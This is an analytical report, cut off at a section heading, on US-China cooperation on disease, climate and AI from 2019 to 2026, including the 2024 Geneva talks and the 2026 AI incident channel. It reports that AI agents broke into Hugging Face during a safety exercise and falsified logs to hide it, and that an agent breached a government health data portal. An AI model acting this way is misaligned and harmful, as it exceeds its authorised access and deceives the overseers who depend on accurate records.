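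The CDC's Beijing office shrank from 47 staff in March 2019, eight of them Americans, to 14 that December, three of them Americans, according to agency figures in *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0* (Greenberg, 2020). The programme for detecting new outbreaks lost all four of its Americans. Its money came from a fund that Congress had created after Ebola, which ran out in 2019, and the White House did not ask for it to be refilled. An American who trained field epidemiologists inside China's disease agency left in July 2019. The CDC said it had cut her post because of China's "excellent technical capability", according to Reuters' *US slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak*, but an American official told Reuters the reason was that the White House saw the relationship as one-sided.

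Nobody can show that more staff in the office would have changed what followed. Scott McNabb, a former CDC epidemiologist, told Reuters that the problem was Chinese censorship, not the absence of American staff. But in January 2020 the remaining staff had little access to information and no regular contact with an overworked and politically cautious Chinese agency.

### COVID-19

The first warnings came faster than they had in 2003. The WHO's Beijing office noticed a statement about the outbreak on a Wuhan government website on 31 December 2019. By 3 January, the heads of the two countries' disease agencies were speaking by phone. According to ChinaFile's *Is U.S.-China Cooperation on COVID-19 Still Possible?*, the Chinese message was alarming enough that the CDC's director, Robert Redfield, passed it on to the health secretary. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January,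 which let laboratories around the world begin work on tests and vaccines.

But officials in Wuhan had accused a doctor who raised the alarm in December of spreading rumours. The Associated Press later reported that Chinese government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome more than a week before it was published. Beijing did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading from person to person.

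The two presidents still discussed working together in a call on 7 February, and the United States sent China nearly 18 tons of medical supplies. An American CDC expert joined a WHO mission to China that month, though Seligsohn finds little sign that the US government used what he learned. On 25 February, the CDC first told Americans to prepare for an outbreak at home. The same day, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo accused China of mishandling the epidemic through censorship, the Reuters journalist Marisa Taylor reported. Trump began to call the disease the "Chinese virus". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army had brought it to Wuhan, and China expelled American reporters from three newspapers. In July, Trump gave notice that the United States would leave the WHO.

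Cooperation on COVID-19 broke down partly because the danger was so great. SARS killed fewer than 800 people worldwide and nobody in the United States, so no American politician had to answer for it. COVID-19 killed about 350,000 Americans in 2020, a presidential election year. Both governments needed someone to blame, and joint investigations might have produced evidence of their own mistakes. An emergency also lowers δ in the repeated game, in effect, because a government that needs masks or someone to blame this month will care less about what its rival withholds next year.

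Seligsohn thinks Washington made things worse by abandoning the method that had worked in 2003, when it let the WHO go first. She points out that China admitted a WHO team to Wuhan in January 2020, much sooner than it had admitted one to Guangdong, but that the virus spread faster. Her account is generous to Beijing in saying there is no indication that China was hiding what it knew about the virus's origins. In June 2025, the WHO's advisory group said China still had not provided genetic sequences from early patients that the group had asked for.

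The partnership did not recover after the emergency ended. President Joe Biden kept the United States in the WHO, but Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025, which took effect a year later. In June 2026, American and Chinese experts met in Hangzhou for unofficial talks. In the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on Healthcare Consensus Agreement* (2026), they agreed that conditions for health cooperation had "continued to deteriorate" over the past year. They blamed both governments' security concerns about health data, biotechnology and AI. China had also become a leading producer of new drugs, so the United States was now competing with a country it had once helped to train.

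### Climate agreements between leaders

Climate cooperation depended on presidents from the start. In Beijing on 12 November 2014, Obama promised to cut American emissions 26 to 28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025, and Xi promised that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. American critics complained that China had promised to do nothing for sixteen years. But each country had used the other's inaction as an excuse, and the announcement removed that excuse and helped make the Paris Agreement possible a year later.

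Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Biden rejoined it in February 2021 and sent John Kerry to negotiate with China's climate envoy, Xie Zhenhua. That November, at the United Nations climate talks in Glasgow, the two men surprised other delegations with a joint declaration. China said it would draw up a national plan on methane, and the two countries promised a working group that would meet in the first half of 2022.

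China had already warned that this cooperation might not last. In September 2021, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told Kerry that the United States wanted climate to be an oasis in the relationship, but that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later become desert.

### August 2022

Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, arrived in Taiwan on 2 August 2022, and China began large military exercises around the island. On 5 August, *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2022) listed eight channels that China was closing. China "cancelled" the three military channels and "suspended" the other five.

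| Channel | Action on 5 August 2022 | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | Suspended | Biden and Xi agreed to resume them on 14 November 2022 |
| Defence Policy Coordination Talks, between the two defence ministries | Cancelled | 8–9 January 2024 |
| Counternarcotics cooperation | Suspended | Agreed in November 2023; a working group met on 30 January 2024 |
| Maritime safety meetings between the two militaries | Cancelled | 3–4 April 2024 |
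| Repatriation of illegal immigrants | Suspended | By late June 2024, when a charter flight carried 116 people to China |
| Talks between theatre commanders, who lead forces in a region | Cancelled | A video call on 10 September 2024 |
| Legal assistance in criminal matters | Suspended | No clear public date |
| Cooperation against transnational crime | Suspended | No clear public date |

These channels were unrelated to Pelosi's visit, and the American officials who ran them had not arranged it. Biden had said publicly that the military thought the trip was a bad idea, but a president cannot order the Speaker not to go. China was therefore punishing the executive branch for the Speaker's decision.

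The choice of channels makes more sense if we consider which side valued them more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a channel is worth 3 a month to Washington and 1 to Beijing. If it closes for ten months, Washington loses 30 and Beijing loses only 10, so Beijing will close it if it values the protest at more than 10. Washington should then be willing to make concessions worth up to 3 a month to reopen it. If the channel were worth 3 a month to both, Beijing would lose 30 by making the same protest. Most of the list fits this pattern. Americans were dying from fentanyl made with Chinese chemicals, while China had no comparable epidemic. Chinese officers had long argued that safety rules at sea mainly helped American ships and aircraft operate close to China's coast. Beijing did not restrict trade with the United States, which would have hurt China badly.

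China also used the counternarcotics channel, which it had suspended in protest over Taiwan, to win an unrelated concession. When the two presidents agreed to restore the channel in November 2023, the United States lifted trade restrictions on a forensic institute belonging to China's police ministry, as Beijing had demanded.

The suspensions did little to change American behaviour towards Taiwan. Another congressional delegation landed in Taipei nine days after the announcement. The next Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California in April 2023 instead of going to the island, but China's military exercises are at least as likely to explain that choice as the suspensions.

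A new dispute then delayed repairs in February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon and China refused a call from the American defence secretary. The military channels, which exist to keep such incidents from escalating, stayed shut during one of the tensest periods in years. Climate talks, where both governments still wanted results, resumed after about three months.

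### From Sunnylands to the American exit

Kerry and Xie reached a new agreement at Sunnylands, an estate in California, and their governments published it on 14 November 2023. The two countries supported tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030, and said that their next climate targets would cover all greenhouse gases across the whole economy. They also agreed to start the working group they had promised in Glasgow two years earlier.

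On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump ordered the United States to leave the Paris Agreement again, and the country sent no delegation to that year's UN climate talks, according to E&E News' *Trump quits pivotal 1992 climate treaty*. On 7 January 2026, his administration announced that it would withdraw from 66 international bodies, including the 1992 UN climate convention and the scientific panel that assesses climate research (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations*). No other country has left the convention.

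The United States was officially absent again in November 2026, when delegates at the COP31 climate talks in Antalya failed to agree on their main text. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the text in the final hours, largely because it lacked clear references to fossil fuels. Democratic politicians at the talks promised that the United States would return. One of them, Representative Yassamin Ansari, admitted in Reuters' *US Democrats raise hopes of climate comeback at COP31* that they had made the same promise after Trump's first term.

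American elections did far more damage to climate cooperation than Taiwan did. The United States withdrew from the Paris Agreement twice, neither time because of a quarrel with China. It rejoined more than three and a half years after Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, whereas China's suspension of climate talks over Taiwan in 2022 lasted about three months. At a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, China agreed to buy at least 10 million tons of American coal in each of the next two years, according to a White House account reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the same account, China had acted on American information in August to arrest 21 people for supplying drug chemicals. China had closed both the climate and the drug channels in 2022, but by 2026 the drug channel, which was the one Washington still wanted, was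 working again.

### What continued without talks

One defence of this record is that official talks matter less than they seem to. On 16 August 2022, eleven days after China suspended the talks, Biden signed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history. China added about 87 gigawatts of solar power that year and about 217 the next. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed climate agreements with Chinese authorities during a visit in October 2023. After the failure in Antalya, the Chinese delegation expressed "deep disappointment" but urged countries to keep faith in the UN process, according to Global Times' *Chinese environmental official expresses 'deep disappointment' as COP31 ends without major deal* (2026).

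Scientific work was fairly resilient too. An American influenza specialist stayed in post in Beijing through the cuts of 2019, and the main American research funders continued some joint projects on infectious disease. Similarly, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), expert contacts on AI have lasted better than official ones because they never depended on sponsorship from national leaders.

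The defence is right about clean energy, but this supports only a limited conclusion, because China builds solar panels to sell them and to reduce its need for imported fuel. It would do so even without the United States. When such interests work against climate action, nothing replaces the talks. Congress repealed much of Biden's climate law in July 2025, and no Chinese official was in a position to bargain over it. Talks probably mattered most for methane, where the commercial rewards are smaller. A week before the Sunnylands statement, China published the methane plan it had promised in Glasgow, although the plan had no numerical target for cuts.

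### Where AI resembles each danger

AI accidents resemble disease outbreaks in their early stages. The first people to notice may be laboratory employees with good reasons to keep quiet, just as officials in Guangdong and Wuhan had reasons to hide outbreaks from Beijing. A government cannot pass on a warning it has not received, so an incident channel depends on each country's rules requiring its companies to report. Speed is a worse problem for AI than for disease. China responded faster in 2020 than in 2003, but the virus also spread faster and outpaced the response. Harmful software can spread worldwide in minutes.

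The phone call of 3 January 2020 also shows the limits of such a channel. The warning arrived and a senior official took it seriously, yet within three months the two governments were accusing each other of starting the pandemic. A warning about a runaway AI system would help the country that received it, but it would also be an admission that the receiver could publish. The best protection against this may be that either country could be the source of the next AI accident. A government that may soon have to report its own accident has more reason to respond with restraint to the other's report. With respiratory diseases, Washington expected new ones to come from China, so most of the demands for openness were directed at Beijing.

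The slower risks of AI are more like climate change. A country that holds back a powerful system for more testing immediately loses sales and perhaps its lead, while the benefit comes later and goes to everyone. Each government can therefore wait for the other to move first. After the September 2026 summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

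Delaying cooperation may do less harm with climate change than with AI. Every ton of carbon that one country avoids emitting does some good whatever the other emits, but careful testing in the United States would not contain a dangerous system that escaped from a Chinese laboratory, or vice versa. Companies also profit from making solar panels, while AI developers profit in a similar way from slowing down only where customers will pay for safer systems.

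Beijing could also suspend an AI dialogue as easily as it suspended the climate talks, whether over Taiwan or American controls on chip exports. On the reasoning above, it would be less likely to do so if it needed the channel as much as Washington did. How much it needs the channel depends on whether Chinese leaders expect to get useful warnings from it or only American complaints.

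## Official and unofficial AI talks, 2023 to 2025

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks lasted one day, and each side mainly raised complaints with the other. More than two years passed without a second round. The Biden administration worried that a company could lose control of an advanced AI system, but Chinese officials did not yet treat this as an urgent problem. Experts from the two countries, some of whom shared the worry, kept meeting during this time.

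### One day in Geneva

The two governments had already taken two easy steps in November 2023. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union agreed that many AI risks cross borders and are best addressed through international cooperation. Two weeks later, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI.

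Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation to Geneva, which also included Commerce Department officials, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). China sent diplomats, Communist Party foreign policy officials, and representatives of its science and industry ministries, economic planning commission and internet regulator. Neither side listed a defence ministry among its participants.

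Before the Geneva talks, the Americans had ruled out much of what might have interested China. One official told reporters that Washington would not discuss joint research and that its technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation", according to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. Those policies included the export controls that keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024) reported that neither side expected to issue a joint statement.

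The American and Chinese accounts of the first intergovernmental dialogue on AI had little in common. Washington said it had raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC", but did not say what misuse it meant. In CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the Chinese side objected to American "restrictions and repression" and said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Keaten and Chan (2024) pointed out in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that a leading role for the UN could sideline the United States, which would have suited China.

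### Why the talks went nowhere

Most public explanations come from Americans, who largely blame China. Four attendees said in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that the Chinese side dismissed runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), Center called his counterparts courteous but said they "decided to play for geopolitical advantage".

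A common explanation is that the wrong people met. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) writes that the United States sent technical experts, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. But the White House's list shows that China also sent people from several agencies that deal with technology, so the Chinese delegates' instructions may have mattered more than their expertise. Ryan Hass, who helped run Xi's 2015 visit to Washington as an American official, puts more of the blame on poor preparation. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he called the meeting "shambolic" and said the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

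Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit any capability "as being a trap". They had some reason to, since the United States had explicitly designed its chip controls to protect its lead in AI (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). In 2026, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster was still warning that safety talks could become another way to contain China, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026).

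Sullivan also thinks that Chinese officials found the risk of losing control of AI abstract and not very relevant to how China was using the technology. If so, the shared danger did little to change how much Beijing valued cooperation. Daniel Remler, who attended the talks for the State Department, doubts that China was as uninterested in the most advanced AI, or as unaware of its risks, as it claimed. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese technologists watch American AI closely. Either way, China had little to gain in Geneva once the Americans refused to discuss chips.

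### What Biden and Xi said in Lima

The two governments agreed on a narrower point six months later. Paul Scharre of the Center for New American Security noted in *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (Keaten, 2024) that the United States had pledged in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for any use of nuclear weapons. The State Department had since pressed China and Russia to make the same commitment, according to *US, China to discuss AI risks* (BusinessLIVE, 2024).

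On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, about two months before Biden left office. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says that they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point. Sullivan told reporters in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that it was the first time the two countries had said this.

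The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but some later accounts describe it more broadly. Bucknall and colleagues and the Los Angeles Times both write that the leaders agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Under the statement, AI could still interpret warning data or suggest targets, and a president with a few minutes to decide might have little else to go on.

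The statement also required no visible sacrifice. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), Sullivan said it did not arise from concern that either country was about to let AI make the decision. Rather than a formal agreement, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes two parallel declarations, in which neither country's restraint depended on the other's and the governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

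Charlie Andrade takes a more generous view in *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026), writing that the Lima statement was more than the two governments had agreed on any other shared problem in fifteen years. That overlooks their 2014 climate announcement, which included emissions targets. He is more convincing when he treats the statement as something to build on. He suggests a working-level channel for reporting incidents that involve AI in military command systems.

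Neither government appears to have repudiated the Lima statement, even after a change of American president. The closest they seem to have come to jointly reaffirming it was in 2026, when, according to the American account, they agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions. Outsiders cannot observe how military commands make decisions, so they cannot tell whether either government has ignored the statement. There is also no sign that either side has had to give anything up to keep to it.

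### The halt

Sullivan said he told the incoming Trump team that they should continue the dialogue, but they "didn't seem particularly interested in it". RSIS (2024), written by an analyst at a Singapore research institute and published a week after the Geneva talks, had warned that a Trump administration might suspend them. But the halt cannot be entirely Trump's doing, since the Biden administration did not hold another round in the eight months it had left after Geneva.

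The two countries cooperated a little at the United Nations in 2024, when they co-sponsored each other's resolutions on AI. Like the Bletchley Declaration, the resolutions did not require either country to change what it was doing.

In 2025, Washington turned away from joint governance of AI more broadly. Yaqi Li's essay for China Focus lists the main steps. Trump revoked Biden's central executive order on AI safety on his first day in office. In February, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. In June, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in July, the administration's AI Action Plan directed agencies to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. In September, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States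 rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. China supported multilateral oversight at the same meeting. Li considers this a reversal of the two countries' positions two years earlier, although China had already called in Geneva for the UN to take a leading role.

The AI talks seem to have lapsed, unlike the climate and military channels that China publicly closed in 2022. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, they agreed to a one-year trade truce, but no arrangement on AI followed. Better relations were therefore not enough to restart the talks while the US government saw little use in them.

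Many American policymakers also thought that talking would slow them down. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the think tank CSIS, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that there was almost no support among them for formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw a "winner-takes-all race". In the repeated game, this belief can make cooperation impossible however patient the two governments are.

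### The experts kept talking

Track II talks bring together experts who do not represent their governments. The longest-running US-China series on AI is a dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing started in October 2019. According to Li, it has held twelve rounds with delegations of nearly 40 experts and continued through the pandemic, the trade war and two changes of American president. Its main product is a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. The two institutions published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026.

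A shared glossary commits nobody to any policy, but it could help the two governments settle disputes. If they used the word "autonomous" differently, for instance, they would find it hard to agree on whether a system was autonomous.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety focus on technical dangers. Leading researchers from both countries have met five times since October 2023, in Britain, China and Italy. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on five red lines: AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive the people responsible for them about any of this.

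The red lines leave difficult terms undefined. Andrade proposes that both governments test new systems against three of the red lines before release, but he acknowledges that officials would first have to define self-improvement, help with a weapon and autonomous action. Almost any capable chatbot helps a chemist somewhat, so a rule about weapons has to specify how much help is too much. Schelling would expect a limit on the amount of help to be harder to maintain than a limit that separates two kinds of conduct.

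There were also many smaller contacts. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that while the two governments were preparing for Geneva, Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, was preparing for a closed Track II meeting in Thailand. According to Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, the Beijing organisation Concordia AI had counted 12 such dialogues between China and the West by 2026.

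### Did research survive because it needed no sponsor?

Li argues that research cooperation on AI governance intensified during the political freeze. Private foundations paid for it, and universities and independent groups ran it. He thinks it lasted because it did not need diplomatic agreements, government money or political support. Climate cooperation, by contrast, depended on presidents and envoys, and it shrank when Trump withdrew American support.

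He adds three reasons specific to AI. A flawed system built in San Francisco can harm people in Shanghai, and vice versa, so each side can use what the other learns about the risks. No established scientific body assesses AI for governments the way the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses warming, which leaves work for researchers to do. People who trained or worked together at places such as Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI now hold posts in several countries, so they can stay in touch even if one dialogue closes.

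There is good evidence that the cooperation survived. In July 2025, while the US government was renaming its institutions and publishing its plan to counter China, researchers from both countries met in Shanghai to discuss deceptive AI. That summer, 88 people from 11 countries signed the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety. In March 2026, people from the American group that convenes the International Dialogues discussed with scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai how the two countries' AI rules compare.

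It is harder to show that cooperation intensified, because Li lists meetings and publications without measuring how much the two sides worked together before and after 2025. Bucknall and colleagues found that Chinese researchers were the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety papers since 2017, but most of those papers had no foreign co-author. Their complete figures also stop before 2023, so they cannot show what happened during Trump's second term.

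Li's comparison with climate is also uneven, because he compares AI research with climate diplomacy instead of comparing the same activity in both fields. Official talks stopped in both fields, and scientific work on shared dangers continued through several of the political breaks described earlier. Research may be easier to keep going than diplomacy, whatever the subject.

Li's claim about sponsors fits the American side much better than the Chinese one. By his own account, the research network that Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 includes two agencies with direct government ties. The Chinese government could make it very hard for such researchers to meet Americans, so they need it to at least tolerate the meetings. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, says the talks rest on mutual interest rather than mutual trust. They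 also give each government "total deniability", because officials can use an idea or disown it. This deniability may explain the talks' survival as well as Li's account does, since a government has little reason to stop talks that require nothing of it.

The same freedom limits what the talks achieve, and Li concedes that little of the research reaches policymakers. In Washington, the foundations that fund safety dialogues and the think tanks that advise Congress on competing with China work in largely separate professional circles. Li considers the Brookings-Tsinghua glossary more precise than any AI terminology the US government has produced, but the US has no procedure for incorporating it into technical standards. Chinese researchers influence their own government more directly, but Americans cannot always tell whether a Chinese colleague is giving a personal view or the government's.

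He proposes setting up liaisons with each country's standards body, hiring more dialogue participants into government, and briefing officials regularly. As an example of such hiring, he cites Jade Leung, who moved from Oxford's centre to become chief technology officer of Britain's AI safety institute. None of these measures would remove the main obstacle of 2025, which was that the US administration didn't want to govern AI jointly with China.

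Chinese attitudes changed somewhat in these years. Center says more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously and the country's leaders speak about them a little more openly. Concordia AI found that China's monthly output of papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to The Korea Times. But only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety evaluation results alongside any release in the previous year. The dialogues may have contributed to the change, but China's own AI systems were also becoming more capable, which gave researchers there more reason to worry about them.

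### Could safety research help a rival?

American critics worry more that the exchanges help China catch up than that they achieve nothing. In 2026, Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that a channel with Beijing would probably involve intellectual property theft. Technical exchange can also help a rival without theft, because many methods that make AI safer also make it more useful.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives several examples of safety work that can serve other purposes. Developers use human ratings to train AI systems to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, but the same method can teach a system to repeat Communist Party ideology. A test of whether AI can carry out cyberattacks can also help train it to do so. Research into how AI systems work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would be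 especially valuable to Chinese companies short of advanced chips.

Safer systems may also encourage riskier uses. In a hypothetical case, if a shared technique halved the chance of a serious accident in each military AI system and China responded by deploying three times as many systems, the expected number of accidents would rise by half.

The United States weighed a similar risk when deciding whether to share permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s, it shared basic designs with the Soviet Union because a Soviet accident could have started a war. It later withheld the technology from Pakistan, partly because American officials feared that better control would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. RAND also sees a case for talks such as Li's, because earlier contact between experts had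 made cooperation with Moscow easier, while a lack of contact had hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan.

One reply to the critics is that Chinese researchers would discover most of these methods anyway. RAND accepts this, but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter if AI begins to improve much faster. Safety talks also give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses, according to former American officials cited in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Chinese officials can presumably learn similar things about the United States.

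How much a rival gains depends on what the two sides share. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint work could expose secrets or let one side hide a flaw in software that both use. They find less risk in verification research and shared protocols, though they do not compare the benefits of different topics. Some of them work for the group that convenes the International Dialogues. The dialogues' best-known results, a glossary and a list of red lines, give a rival little help because neither explains how to build a better AI system. RAND likewise recommends starting with non-technical subjects such as incident reporting. The United States might learn more than it shares about incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required companies to report some incidents.

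## The AI agreements of 2026

Trump held no official talks with China about AI for nearly sixteen months after returning to office. During his state visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, he and Xi agreed to open a dialogue on AI between their governments. They added the incident channel in September and, by the American account, the understanding on humans in military decisions in November. They reached these agreements without a common enemy and while their trade war was only suspended. Fear of AI may be sustaining the arrangement, but so may the two presidents' wish for calm relations, since the arrangement has required little of either so far.

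### From Beijing to Shenzhen

At the Beijing summit, the United States and China decided to talk about AI but gave few details. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (17 May 2026) announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and a visit by Xi to Washington in the autumn. The presidents also agreed on a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods". The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that this phrase seemed to exclude AI, advanced chips and Taiwan from the board's work.

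On 21 July, Reuters reported that the two governments were planning AI talks for September. Bessent would lead the American side, but the dates, participants and agenda were still open, according to Quartz (2026). Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York the weekend before Xi came to Washington. A few days earlier, Bessent had said that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" and that he expected the talks to cover both open and closed models (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). He also proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

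Trump's public position was much less cooperative. On the morning of 24 September, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Hours later, Xi spoke beside him at the White House of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Late the next night, the White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel.

In a speech at a New York dinner on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He did not say whether the incident channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called for wider cooperation in trade, technology and culture and quoted a saying that the future is bright but the road is winding, according to iFeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能*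 (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year, and China published an account of it the same day. In Washington the next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win the AI race, and noted that he gave no details.

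The dialogue's next round was due by the end of November. The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The US-China AI dialogue gets under way") that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date. On 24 November, the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the round in a caption as planned for that month, so the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen does not seem to have counted as the round. There seems to be no public confirmation that officials met on the 27th. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

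### Did the summer's incidents cause the agreement?

In July, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. When Hugging Face's staff tried to defend the company with closed American models, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council about this in September, Roytburg reported.

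These incidents do not explain why Washington and Beijing decided to hold a dialogue or when they planned to hold it. The presidents had agreed to it in May, and OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. The company worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. One day later, Reuters already had five sources for the plan to hold talks in September. Officials expected to hold them before Xi's visit on 24 September, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), and the White House had announced in May that he would visit in the autumn.

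The summer's incidents explain the incident channel better than they explain the talks. Public accounts of the May agreement mention a dialogue but no channel. On 3 September, after the attack on Hugging Face, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposed that the two governments name emergency contact points for AI. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) cites the attack as a reason for keeping in touch. Bessent made his notification proposal less than three weeks after Xiao's. Researchers at RAND had already recommended incident reporting as a starting point in 2025, so the incidents probably moved an existing idea onto the official agenda. Without them, AI talks would very likely still have taken place in September, but perhaps without an agreement on a channel.

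According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July. This explanation flatters Beijing, and it has the same problem with dates, because the partnerships also came after the May agreement.

Good relations cannot be the whole explanation either, since the trade truce of October 2025 brought no arrangement on AI. By May 2026, Friedman and Mundie were already alarmed about AI hacking. The most plausible reason for the change is that people inside the US government were similarly alarmed, months before the attack on Hugging Face. However, no public record shows how much this alarm mattered to Trump.

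### The American and Chinese versions

The two governments described their September agreement separately. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, quotes the American fact sheet. Caixin gives the Chinese terms alongside an article by Gilad Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What the US-China AI dialogue should discuss next"). For Shenzhen, the Chinese account comes from the state news agency, as reported by Global Times (2026), and the American account comes from Trump's and Bessent's remarks to journalists.

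| Point | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | China-US AI dialogue |
| Subject | "Risks and benefits related to SI" | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Warnings | "Bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A channel for communicating about AI-related incidents |
| Next round | By November | In November |
| Shenzhen: human control | No major military operation without a human involved (Bessent) | AI should always remain under human control (Xi) |
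| Shenzhen: safety measures | "Joint guardrails" (Trump) | More communication and coordination on safety risks (Xi) |

The American and Chinese versions from September match closely except in what they call the technology. According to the White House, the two sides agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese wording in Caixin uses the ordinary Chinese term for AI. The name itself matters little, but the White House described as agreed something that does not appear in the Chinese wording. That is a reason for caution about the November claims, where the two versions differ on substance.

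Both versions pair risks with benefits, so China could bring up access to chips and the United States could answer that it came to discuss safety, much as the two sides did in Geneva in 2024. Neither version defines what counts as an incident.

The governments also categorize the talks differently. China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Although the Board of Trade left AI out, AI still entered the trade talks, which brings the risk of linkage that Schelling warned about.

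The trade mechanism may nevertheless protect the AI talks from some disputes. When China protested over Taiwan in 2022, it closed other channels but kept the trade channel open. A dispute over Taiwan might therefore harm AI talks held under the trade mechanism less than it would harm a separate AI channel, though a dispute over trade could harm them more.

### Humans in military decisions

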